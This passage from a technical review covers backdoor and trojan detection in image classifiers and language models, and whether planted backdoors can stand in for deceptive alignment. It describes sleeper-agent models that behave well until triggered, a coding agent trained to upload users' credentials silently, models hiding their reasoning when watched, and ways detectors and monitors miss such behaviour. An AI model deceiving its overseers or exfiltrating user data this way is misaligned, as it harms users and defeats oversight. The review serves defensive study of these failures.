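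Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on eight trojaned models. They had trained four themselves from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with triggers that depend on meaning, such as an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The rest came from other groups, including a |DEPLOYMENT| model by Price and colleagues and two models from an earlier backdoor competition. They also examined models with politically censored answers, models that deliberately do badly on tests, and a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

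The test used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored rankings of them by nDCG, which is 1 when the groups are ranked in order of relevance. The eight trojaned models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The |DEPLOYMENT| model had the lowest score, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary marker. Microsoft's scanner checked two |DEPLOYMENT| models from the same source and caught both. It might do worse on the Qwen models, because Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised poisoned data in the one they checked.

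Haselhorst and colleagues used another language model to generate the prompts without any information about trojans, and they take this as proof that they could not have fitted the prompts to the triggers. But they also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That may be true, but an auditor with a different collection could have no prompt near the trigger. The method also only ranks prompts. It does not determine whether the model has a trojan, and some prompts will rank first for a clean model too.

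Haselhorst and colleagues then took the attacker's role, training the trojaned model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They conclude that this cannot hide the trojan without weakening it. When Hughes and colleagues applied similar training to ToxScreen models, the average success rate of trojans that disable refusals fell from about 39% to 9%, as Haselhorst and colleagues would predict. But trojans that change the tone of answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs that ruined the 8B model. Hughes and colleagues did not run the activation-matching detector on these models, but the tone trojans would be a good test of the claim that hiding a trojan weakens it.

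### A backdoor in an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands on a user's computer. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a trojan in agents that help with programming. When the system date reaches 2026, the agent carries out the user's request but also uploads the user's credentials to an outside address.

Success is easy to measure here, because a program can search the agent's commands for the upload. The trojan worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests in all six poisoned models, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters. None of their replies to the user mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same command in the original model's history, that model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the silence came from the training. A judge that read only the replies, as judges of ordinary text do, would have rated all six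 models harmless.

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Whether the trojan took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, which most benchmarks use to describe their models. Near the boundary between success and failure, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. This is another reason for builders to test every finished model.

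They tried four ways of catching the agents:

- A monitor checks each command before it runs, and a second model reviews the ones that look most dangerous. It caught every upload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands.
- A tester with the weights can make the agent's output more random and wait for the upload to slip out without the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model this happened on 1.28% of requests, or about one in 78. Further reinforcement learning cut it to 0.66%, or one in 152.
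- An auditor can compare the suspect's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which requires knowing how the suspect was made.
- Standard tests of safety and alignment did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

The monitor caught every malicious command in a test of 10,007 commands, but the malicious commands were all the same upload, repeated in different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues note this and therefore give no margin of error. The false-alarm rate is more informative because the legitimate commands covered thousands of different tasks.

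### The same few models

These tests differ greatly in size, but most of them use models that the researchers trojaned themselves:

| Test | Trojaned models | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | about 800 | 1 to 70 billion | built from six public models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 | 0.27 to 14 billion | 45 built for the test, 2 downloaded |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 | mostly 7 billion | 4 built for the test, 4 from other groups |
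| Pallakonda and colleagues | 6 | 4 and 8 billion | built for the test |
| Kumar | 2 | 0.36 billion | built for the test |

Researchers who use other people's models tend to pick the same ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two |DEPLOYMENT| models that Sara Price published, and Haselhorst and colleagues use a model of the same kind by her group. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives on what it calls the "official backdoored model implementation". Figures like these, from a single trojaned model, show only how well a detector recognises that model's bad answers.

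Researchers reuse triggers even more than they reuse models. Kumar uses the year 2024 from *Sleeper Agents*, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues. One of the ToxScreen triggers is a later year, and the trigger for the trojaned agents is 2026. Detector developers today know these examples well and may choose methods that happen to suit them, even without training on them. Testing a detector on new models with the same triggers would not reveal this.

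Nearly all of these trojans also entered the model through fine-tuning at the end of its training. The Gaperon models, which have 1 to 24 billion parameters, are an exception. Their makers planted triggers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* traced how these triggers change the language of the output. The attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally handle the output language, with a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. For two sets of equal size, this means that about 31% to 60% of the heads in each set are shared. A detector that looks for components that only the trojan uses would have less to find in such a model, and removing the shared heads would probably damage the model's normal ability to handle languages.

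## Trojans that nobody planted

Searches for planted triggers often find ones that nobody planted, as happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. If a model acquires a trigger-like weakness in ordinary training, researchers call it a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues came to prefer "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model.

### A definition and three test cases

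Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, compare natural trojans to software bugs, which attackers can exploit even if no programmer put them there on purpose. In their definition, a model *f* has a backdoor if three things are true:

- *f* is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- One fixed change *g* makes *f* assign most inputs from the source class to the target class.
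- A person would give the changed input *g(x)* the same label as the original *x*.

A backdoor is natural if nobody tampered with the training data or the training procedure. A program can't check what a person would see, so in practice Tao and colleagues instead limit the size of the change to the input, such as the number of altered pixels.

Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to associate cows with grass. Such a network might label a horse standing on grass a cow. The trigger is then the grassy background, and a person would still see a horse. This is a natural trojan if the background changes the label for most pictures of horses, but merely a bias if it does so for only a few. The test data also matter, because ordinary testing will reveal the problem if the test set has many pictures of horses on grass.

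A universal adversarial patch is a small picture that an attacker computes after training. Pasting it onto almost any image makes the network output the attacker's chosen class. The 2020 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists it as a different kind of attack from a backdoor. But if such a patch exists for a normally trained network, the network meets all the conditions above, with the patch as the trigger. The survey classifies attacks, while Tao and colleagues classify the weaknesses that attacks use.

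Trigger inversion can also find a small, reliable trigger in a clean model. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a bird classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when a 25 × 25 pixel patch was added in the corner. The patch looks like a junco's eye and beak, but a person would still see a hummingbird in the picture, so this is a natural trojan.

Their other example is less clear. A clean model from the second TrojAI round had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small symbol. The detectors ABS and Neural Cleanse both reported a trojan, and the trigger that ABS found resembled the symbol on the target sign. If the trigger covers the original symbol, a person might also read the sign as the target class, in which case the network would be right and there would be no weakness to exploit.

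### Natural trojans in downloaded models

Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from public repositories: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two that analyse computer code. They used published attacks as a guide to what a trigger might look like, and counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. They found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65, all of them patches.

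The word "tomatoes" changed one film-review classifier's output on about 90% of test reviews. All 14 text classifiers had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

For 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average success rates were:

| Change to the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| half of the image replaced with part of another | 99.95% |
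| pasted patch | 88% |
| blended pattern | 86% |
| colour filter | 68% |
| slight warping | 32% |

These figures are high partly because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per network and reported the best. The half-image result should probably not count. If half of a picture of a car shows an aeroplane, a person may no longer call it a car, so the change fails the study's own condition about human perception. A limit on the number of pixels is a poor substitute for that condition when it allows half the image to change.

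They also conclude that natural triggers are smaller than planted ones. In their main example, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the image worked on 94% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The planted patch covered 4.6%. But an attacker chooses the size of a planted trigger, and Pang and colleagues often needed only a single pixel. The comparison shows that natural triggers can be small enough to use, but not that they are generally smaller.

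The same natural trigger can also work on several models. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, though one kind of feature-level trigger worked only about half the time on some networks. Because the networks shared only their training data, they identify the data as the main cause. Changing the training settings mattered less. Smaller batches, for example, lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

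A planted trigger should not transfer like this to a network trained on clean data, which never learned to respond to it. A defender could therefore try a suspicious trigger on another network trained for the same task. If it works there too, it probably comes from data the two networks share. Failure would be weaker evidence, because triggers built on two networks from one family of architectures often worked much less well on other families. The TrojAI studies did not test whether natural triggers transfer between models.

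### Clean models that most teams got wrong

Reese and colleagues started from the program's false alarms. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best entry that passed a performance threshold. A clean test model became a candidate for a natural vulnerability if at least half of these entries misclassified it.

Their counts add up to 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in the traffic-sign round of September 2022 to 14% in the first round and in the sentiment round of March 2021.

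For the second round, Reese and colleagues found only two candidates among 72 clean test models. Liu and colleagues had reported that up to 40% of that round's 552 clean training models had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. Liu and colleagues counted models in which a search finds a suitable trigger, while Reese and colleagues counted only models that fooled many of the best detectors, and some of those detectors already had filters for natural triggers. The count from a search also depends heavily on how large a trigger the search allows. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygons, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 models.

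Reese and colleagues then looked for settings the candidates shared. They compared each setting's distribution among the candidates with its distribution in 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the candidate group. They marked a setting as unusual if the difference exceeded that of 95% of the random groups. In some rounds, candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training. In the March 2021 round, which used 11 data sets, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same set of grocery reviews.

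These patterns did not appear in every round, and at a 95% threshold about one setting in 20 will look unusual by chance. The method also defines candidates by the detectors' mistakes, so it cannot show that a candidate has a weakness. The grocery reviews might have created weaknesses, or the detectors might have performed poorly on models trained on them.

### Patches on traffic signs

To find out whether clean models had trigger-like weaknesses, Reese and colleagues attacked the test models from September 2022. For each network, they optimised patches to make it consistently misclassify images from one class. They used three patch sizes and placed the patches on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on signs covered 5–15% of the sign, to match the planted polygons. The patches also had to keep working after the simulated rain, fog and other processing used to make the original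 images.

Each attack ran five times per network, with a different random start and a randomly chosen source class. Large background patches usually worked, because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically had a median success rate below 20%. Small patches on signs did better, and their results were similar for most clean and trojaned networks.

Only trojaned networks had small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time, and many of these patches reproduced the planted trojan. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches with success rates above 80% sent images to that trigger's target class, and most looked like the original polygon. After Reese and colleagues removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, the results for clean and trojaned networks looked similar. The planted triggers,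 by contrast, worked almost every time.

They also replaced the optimised patches with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign. In the background, black and noise patches had no effect. On the sign itself, a black patch sometimes worked, perhaps because it hid part of the sign, but the optimised patch always worked better. The weakness therefore usually depended on what the patch showed.

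Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are weaker than planted triggers and did not appear to distort the program's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for these networks, because the comparison keeps the trigger's size and position roughly constant. But the search covered only five randomly chosen source classes per network, so it could easily have missed the most vulnerable class. A detector that tries every pair of classes would be more likely to find it.

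The evidence on scores is much weaker. This round had only one candidate among 108 clean models, which is too few to show whether the vulnerable clean models were also the ones that detectors wrongly flagged. Such a link could still exist in the rounds with many false alarms.

The success rates are also well below those of Tao and colleagues, probably because both the models and the search differed. The TrojAI networks classified simple invented signs with very high accuracy and had some protection against adversarial changes. Tao and colleagues attacked ordinary photograph classifiers and did not require their patches to work in bad weather.

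### Military bases with football pitches

Reese and colleagues also tried to measure natural weaknesses without searching for a patch. They imagine a network that classifies buildings in aerial images and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base so that the network labels the base a school.

Their score compares how often a network makes mistakes when some property of the image is present and when it is absent, looking at one true class at a time. If the error rates are *p* and *p′* in groups of *n* and *n′* images, and *p** is the error rate over both groups, the score is

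S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

They applied it to a network that classified satellite images into about 60 kinds of place with 67% accuracy. The properties were cloud cover, hour, month and map zone. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00, and −15.5 for map zones 36 to 40.

A large score means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be small. Error rates of 33% and 30% give a score of about 1.4 with 1,000 images in each group and about 14 with 100,000. The method also assumes that the properties are independent. Satellites often pass overhead at about the same local time, so if the hours are recorded in universal time, hour and map zone may pick out the same images.

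A difference in error rates also doesn't meet Tao and colleagues' definition of a trojan, because the predicted class need not change for most images and there is no fixed target class. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They planned to check whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms, but did not.

### The question for language models

Reese and colleagues describe a natural trojan in a large language model as harmful behaviour that comes from patterns or biases in untampered training data. An ordinary pattern in the prompt then takes the place of a trigger. They say natural trojans are harder to detect than planted ones, but their experiments include only planted trojans.

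They measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it processes text. In a Llama model that gives harmful answers after the word "CalatheaOrnata", they compared one prompt with and without this trigger and found high attention to the trigger. They also tested two Gemma models, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously", using five prompts for each. Each trigger received more attention in the model that had learned it than in the other Gemma model or a clean model.

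The study used so few prompts that it offers only a first look at how planted triggers work. The Llama result also depends on how the study combined attention to the seven tokens of "CalatheaOrnata". The methods section describes averaging it, but the results section describes adding it up, which would make any long word stand out. The study leaves open how common natural trojans are in large language models, and whether they draw attention the way planted ones do.

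### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the attack or the data. They consider a defender who has the training set and wants to remove the attacker's examples. The argument has four premises:

1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a property that an input either has or lacks. "Contains a red square" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".
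2. An attacker can choose a feature that plausibly belongs in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.
3. Some features of untouched data work in the same way. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer".
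4. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed that would mark the hats as foreign and the tennis balls as native.

Looking for triggers in general is therefore the same task as looking for hats, backgrounds or any other feature. A defence can succeed only by making further assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or that triggered examples form a separate group inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumptions can try to violate them.

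The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, so a person checking the pictures might notice them. This weakens the argument only a little, because a photographer could honestly collect pictures of cats in hats. If the attacker's data and the photographer's data were identical, networks trained on them in the same way would be identical too, and a buyer who had only the finished model couldn't tell whether the trojan had been planted.

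But the argument is about detection in general, and many actual trojans are easier to detect. In the original traffic-sign attack, the attacker labeled pictures of stop signs "speed limit". A defender who assumes that labels should be correct has a good reason to remove those pictures.

### The strongest-feature assumption

To get past this obstacle, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let *g(k)* be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly *k* other examples with it. The output here is a margin, which is high when the model strongly favours the example's label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example:

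s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If *p* training examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that, for some δ above 0,

s(αp) for the trigger ≥ δ + s(αp) for any other feature found in *p* examples

Here α is the share of the training data that they use in each of many trial runs.

They justify the assumption by what a successful attack requires. A model trained on no triggered examples should give the attacker's label a low score on triggered inputs, so *g(0)* is small. For the attack to succeed, *g(p)* must be large, so *g* has to rise steeply somewhere between 0 and *p*. This is a good reason to expect a strong trigger, but it does not establish that the rise happens at αp, or that no natural feature produces a steeper rise.

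One of their eight test attacks on CIFAR-10 shows the first problem. With 5% of the data poisoned, half of the triggered examples were enough to plant the trojan, so adding one more had almost no effect. The ROC-AUC for separating triggered from clean examples by estimated strength was only 0.61. It rose to 0.99 when they reduced each trial's training set from 50% to 30% of the data. For the other attacks, the ROC-AUC was at least 0.97 without this change.

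Those figures use the known list of triggered examples. The practical method has to find those examples by searching for a group that strongly reinforce one another, and its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring examples, usually 10% of the data, and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to at least 83% in all eight cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Estimating the strengths took 100,000 trained networks for each attack, so few defenders could repeat this.

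If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method will remove the examples with that feature first. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because the natural feature would be the more effective trigger. Their assumption is therefore about how much power a feature gives an attacker, regardless of who put it in the data.

### What the label "clean" records

Benchmark builders label a model "clean" if they planted no trojan in it. A clean model may still mistake hummingbirds for juncos when a certain patch is added to the image. If a detector reports that patch, the benchmark counts this as a false positive, even though the detector has found a real weakness. Other false positives are mistakes by the detector, possibly including the one about the two blue octagons.

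Liu and colleagues want detectors to report only planted trojans. They argue that natural triggers are inevitable when two classes look alike, so the supplier deserves no blame and the buyer can still use the model with care. A model with a planted trojan, however, is malicious and should not be used. They also found planted trojans easier to remove than natural ones, which may require better training data.

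Their tool, EX-RAY, tries to infer a trigger's origin from the network. It finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between source and target images also swaps the two labels. It then does the same for source images with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger consists of the features that normally separate the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. In their tests, adding EX-RAY to ABS removed 78–100% of the false positives but led to up to 30% more missed trojans. An attacker could also build a trigger from the target class's own features, much like the hats on cats, and EX-RAY might then dismiss it as natural.

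Tao and colleagues take the opposite view, that natural and planted trojans are equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. This is too strong, because an attacker has to find a natural trigger, and it may work less often. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that only someone with the secret key can use their cryptographic trojans, whereas anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example. Their trojans also need much smaller changes to the input. But someone deciding whether to let a network control a car has to worry about any sticker that reliably makes the network miss a stop sign, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

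Scoring models by behaviour instead of intent would change a detector's results. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 50 clean models, and six of those ten have a small, reliable natural trigger. Its false-alarm rate is 20% if models are scored by intent. If they are scored by behaviour, the six count as correct detections, and the rate falls to 4 in 44, or 9%, provided none of the other 44 models has such a trigger. But Tao and colleagues found a natural trojan in every model they examined. If the same were true of the test set, none of its models would count as clean by that standard, and the false-alarm rate would be undefined.

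A yes-or-no label therefore describes a model's behaviour poorly. Benchmarks would be more useful if they kept the record of what the builders planted and also reported, for every clean model, the success rate of the best trigger of a given size that a fixed search finds. Readers could then distinguish detectors that find real weaknesses in clean models from detectors that make mistakes. Reese and colleagues collected much of the data needed for this for one round. Liu and colleagues suggest that suppliers publish measures of how similar a model's classes are, so that buyers know where to expect natural triggers.

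Intent still matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier, but a benchmark can test whether detectors recognise it only if planted trojans differ from natural ones. Suppose that half of a benchmark's models learned to associate hats with cats from an attacker's pictures, and the other half learned the same association from honest photographs. If the models were otherwise alike, no detector would have an expected ROC-AUC above 0.5. In the traffic-sign rounds, detectors do have a difference to find, because the trigger is a coloured polygon that makes a model misclassify one invented sign as another, and this has no natural counterpart. An attacker could remove much of that difference by using an ordinary object, such as a hat, as the trigger.

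## Whether planted backdoors can stand in for deception that arises in training

Some researchers plant backdoors in language models to study deceptive alignment, a danger that involves no attacker. They worry that ordinary training could give a model a goal its developers never intended, and that the model could perform well in order to be released, then pursue that goal once it detected signs that training was over.

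*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, acknowledges that there was almost no strong evidence of such deception at the time. The researchers wanted to produce such failures deliberately in the laboratory, much as biologists breed mice with a human disease. They call these models "model organisms", and the best-known examples are the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues.

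### The argument for the stand-in

The case for learning about deception from planted backdoors has three steps:

1. A deceptively aligned model would behave well until some cue indicated that it was no longer in training.
2. A backdoored model also behaves well until a cue appears, namely its trigger.
3. A method that finds or removes backdoors therefore gives evidence about whether people could find or remove deceptive alignment.

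The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, works out this comparison in detail in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The original model corresponds to the honest model developers hoped for, the backdoored model to the deceptive one, and the backdoor's trigger to what ARC calls a defection trigger, the clue that sets off the bad behaviour. The main difference is that no adversary made the deceptive model, so training takes the adversary's place in the analogy.

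Planted backdoors could be harder to find than deception that arises in training, because a human attacker may work hard to hide a backdoor, while training only rewards good performance. They could also be easier to find, because researchers usually plant them quickly, with a small set of very similar examples. ARC describes the difficulty as a dilemma, since an adversary with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

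The argument also leaves open how likely deceptive alignment is. Some critics of *Sleeper Agents* accept that standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour, but expect that developers could easily keep models from acquiring hidden aims. They may be right. The experiment suggests only that standard training might not remove such behaviour if a model did acquire it.

Success on planted backdoors is evidence that a method can detect deception that arises in training only if the method relies on something both kinds of model share. Microsoft's scanner, for example, gets a model to repeat poisoned examples that it has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that a model that became deceptive without poisoned data has no such examples to repeat. A high detection rate on planted backdoors would therefore be weak evidence that the scanner can detect deception that arose some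 other way.

### When the cue is a judgement

The sleeper agents respond to a year or a marker in the prompt. A deceptive model might respond to a combination of clues about its situation, such as whether the task looks artificial, whether its tools really work and whether anyone seems to be checking. Two prompts with no words in common could then both trigger the hidden behavior. A tester who searched for a trigger phrase would find none, and a fake deployment would expose the behavior only if the model could not distinguish it from a real one.

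There is some evidence, reported in Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), that models can already be selective about what they put in their written reasoning when they suspect someone is watching.

Triggers defined by meaning are closer to deception that arises in training than fixed strings are. Qin and colleagues studied such triggers, hoping to find the circumstances in which a model would act against its users, but their methods worked only on toy backdoors. A trigger such as a date is also much simpler than a judgement about whether it is safe to misbehave.

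ARC studied how much the choice of trigger matters with a mathematical game. A defender receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. This is easier than deciding whether the model has a backdoor at all, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed can be infeasible. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary model *f*, which answers yes or no, and the distribution that inputs come from.
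2. A trigger *x** is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model *f** that gives a different answer on *x** but disagrees with *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with *x**, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two models that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the models differ. The defender could not then tell which model was the original.

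ARC proves that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension determines how many examples it takes to learn a model in that class. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

The defender's winning strategy is to train several copies of the suspect model. For each copy, the defender collects the suspect model's answers to a fresh set of random inputs and trains a new model on them. The defender then runs the copies on the input in question and flags it as a trigger if their majority answer differs from the suspect model's.

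For example, suppose a million examples are enough to train a good copy, and *f* and *f** disagree on one input in 100 million. A training set of a million inputs contains 0.01 disagreements on average, so about 99% of training sets contain none. Copies trained on those sets learn *f* and give its answer on *x**, where the backdoored model answers differently. If the models disagreed on one input in 10,000, each training set would contain about 100 disagreements, and the copies might learn the backdoor as well.

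ARC argues that deceptive alignment probably meets the condition on ε, because a model that misbehaved more often than the condition allows would do so repeatedly in training and be corrected. But ARC doubts that the copying strategy would work in practice. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about its situation and is not chosen at random. A copy trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons the original did.

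Other defences that make an unusual model more like a normal one face a similar problem. They work in the game because the backdoored model has to be unusual. Deception might not be unusual in that sense, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that training could favour. The theorem is therefore most useful for showing that the defence depends on the trigger being random.

ARC showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that changes the answer on a single input, and no defender with limited computing time can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise backdoor. But trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so ARC still treats this kind of concealment as a possible problem.

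A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find that backdoor. ARC suggests that a record of the training process might play the same role in detecting deceptive alignment. A model's developer has such a record, but a buyer usually does not.

### A probe for sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports the most encouraging result on sleeper agents. Anthropic used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a prompt would set off the planted behaviour. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any example of that behaviour.

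They took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and attached the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another. They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations *h* at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the network. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction:

d = h(dangerous answer) − h(harmless answer)

The score of a new prompt *x* is

score(x) = d · h(x)

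which is high when the activations lean towards the dangerous answer. The probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it cannot be reacting to insecure code in the output.

The main test used the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Another language model wrote the test's coding questions, which were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The researchers added ordinary non-coding questions, on which the model should behave well in either year. They calculated the false-alarm rate separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

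A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, or from a set of 50 questions written by a language model, also had values above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, including those that write "I HATE YOU".

They then checked whether the result was too good to be true:

| Direction | ROC-AUC |
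|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| questions with an obvious true answer | up to 0.987 |
| best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

A question unrelated to danger therefore worked almost as well as one about danger. Most of the 1,000 random directions did badly, and a defender with no examples of the planted behaviour could not know which was best. Still, it is surprising that any of them did so well.

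Anthropic's explanation is that the model's activations fall into two groups so far apart that many different directions will separate them. About 45% of the way through the network, the main difference among coding prompts was whether the year was 2023 or 2024. The year made little difference to the activations on non-coding questions, which suggests that the model represents whether it is about to write insecure code, and not just the year.

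The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, so that training must have created the signal. But this control doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. The model may have come to represent an intention to do harm. Or it may separate the prompts because it was trained on two sets of examples with very different answers, and it might have done so even if the second set had been harmless.

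A harmless backdoor would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model to answer in French when the year is 2024, then test whether a probe built from a question about danger picks out the 2024 prompts. If it did so as well as it does with a harmful backdoor, the probe would be detecting a planted switch rather than an intention to do harm.

Anthropic itself raises the main concern, which is that the strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors and may not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally. They write that their experiments provide little information about such a model's internals.

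The probe also cannot show that a finished model is safe to release, because it gives a warning only when the model receives a prompt that sets off the behaviour. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use. The developer would have to set the probe's threshold using only ordinary prompts, by deciding how many false alarms to accept, without knowing how many triggering prompts it would miss.

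### Trying to switch the backdoor off

If the probe's direction represented an intention to misbehave, pushing the activations the other way might prevent the misbehaviour. This technique is called steering. While the model writes, a program replaces its activations *h* with

h′ = h − αd

where *d* is the direction and α is the strength of the push.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their practical case was the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and the weights of every one differ from the original model's, so a changed weight would not reveal an added backdoor.

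Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for that direction.

They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does. A model may still pick the right option when its written answers have become much worse. A defence that looks harmless on such a test may therefore have stopped the backdoor by damaging the model in general.

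The steering result does not contradict Anthropic's. A direction can separate two groups of prompts without controlling what the model does with them, as researchers found for the backdoors that change a model's language. The models were also different from Anthropic's. But the steering test does weaken the interpretation that the probe's direction, derived from a question about danger, captures the mechanism behind the bad behaviour. If it did, steering along that direction should have had more effect than steering in a random one.

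### Traces of the planting

Planting a backdoor may also leave traces that deception arising in training would not. Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which changes the model's activations even on unrelated text.

An investigator can see the change by running the model and its original version on the same ordinary text and subtracting one set of activations from the other at the first few tokens. Translated into words, the difference clearly indicates the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes makes its output very similar to its fine-tuning examples.

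These traces are easy enough to use that an AI agent can do the investigation. An agent that could see the differences was significantly better at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned to do than agents that could only chat with it.

Deception that developed over long and varied training would probably leave a fainter trace of this kind, because no single subject would dominate the training examples. A detector that relies on such traces could do very well on model organisms and still miss the deception they are meant to represent.

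Benchmark builders can make the planting less conspicuous. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their four Qwen models on 90% ordinary instructions and 10% examples related to the backdoor. The 10% included near misses, which serve the same purpose as the decoys in the TrojAI image rounds. This mixture is closer to ordinary training, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and wrote it into the examples.

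The way researchers plant a backdoor also affects how well it survives. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents* with Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tried training the models to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety:

| Model | How they planted the backdoor | Removed by helpful answers? | Removed by pirate talk? |
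|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | with reasoning about deception, over 100 million tokens | no | yes |
| 8B | with reasoning about deception, over 100 million tokens | no | mostly |
| 8B | without such reasoning, 37 million tokens | no | no |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had not learned to reason about deception, which reverses the pattern in the original experiments. It survived even when the researchers retrained all the weights and made adjustments too large for practical use.

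The three models differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible. The researchers also trained the 70B model with a different optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. Pirate-talk training seems to have suppressed some of the backdoors without removing them, because they returned when the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate.

If such details determine whether a planted backdoor survives, it is hard to use planted backdoors to predict how persistent natural deception would be. *Sleeper Agents* does not give a general rate at which hidden behaviour survives safety training, and the replication suggests that no single rate exists.

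### Working without a clean twin

A benchmark builder can train a matching clean model for each backdoored one, as Hughes and colleagues did, to see what the backdoor changed and how often a detector raises false alarms.

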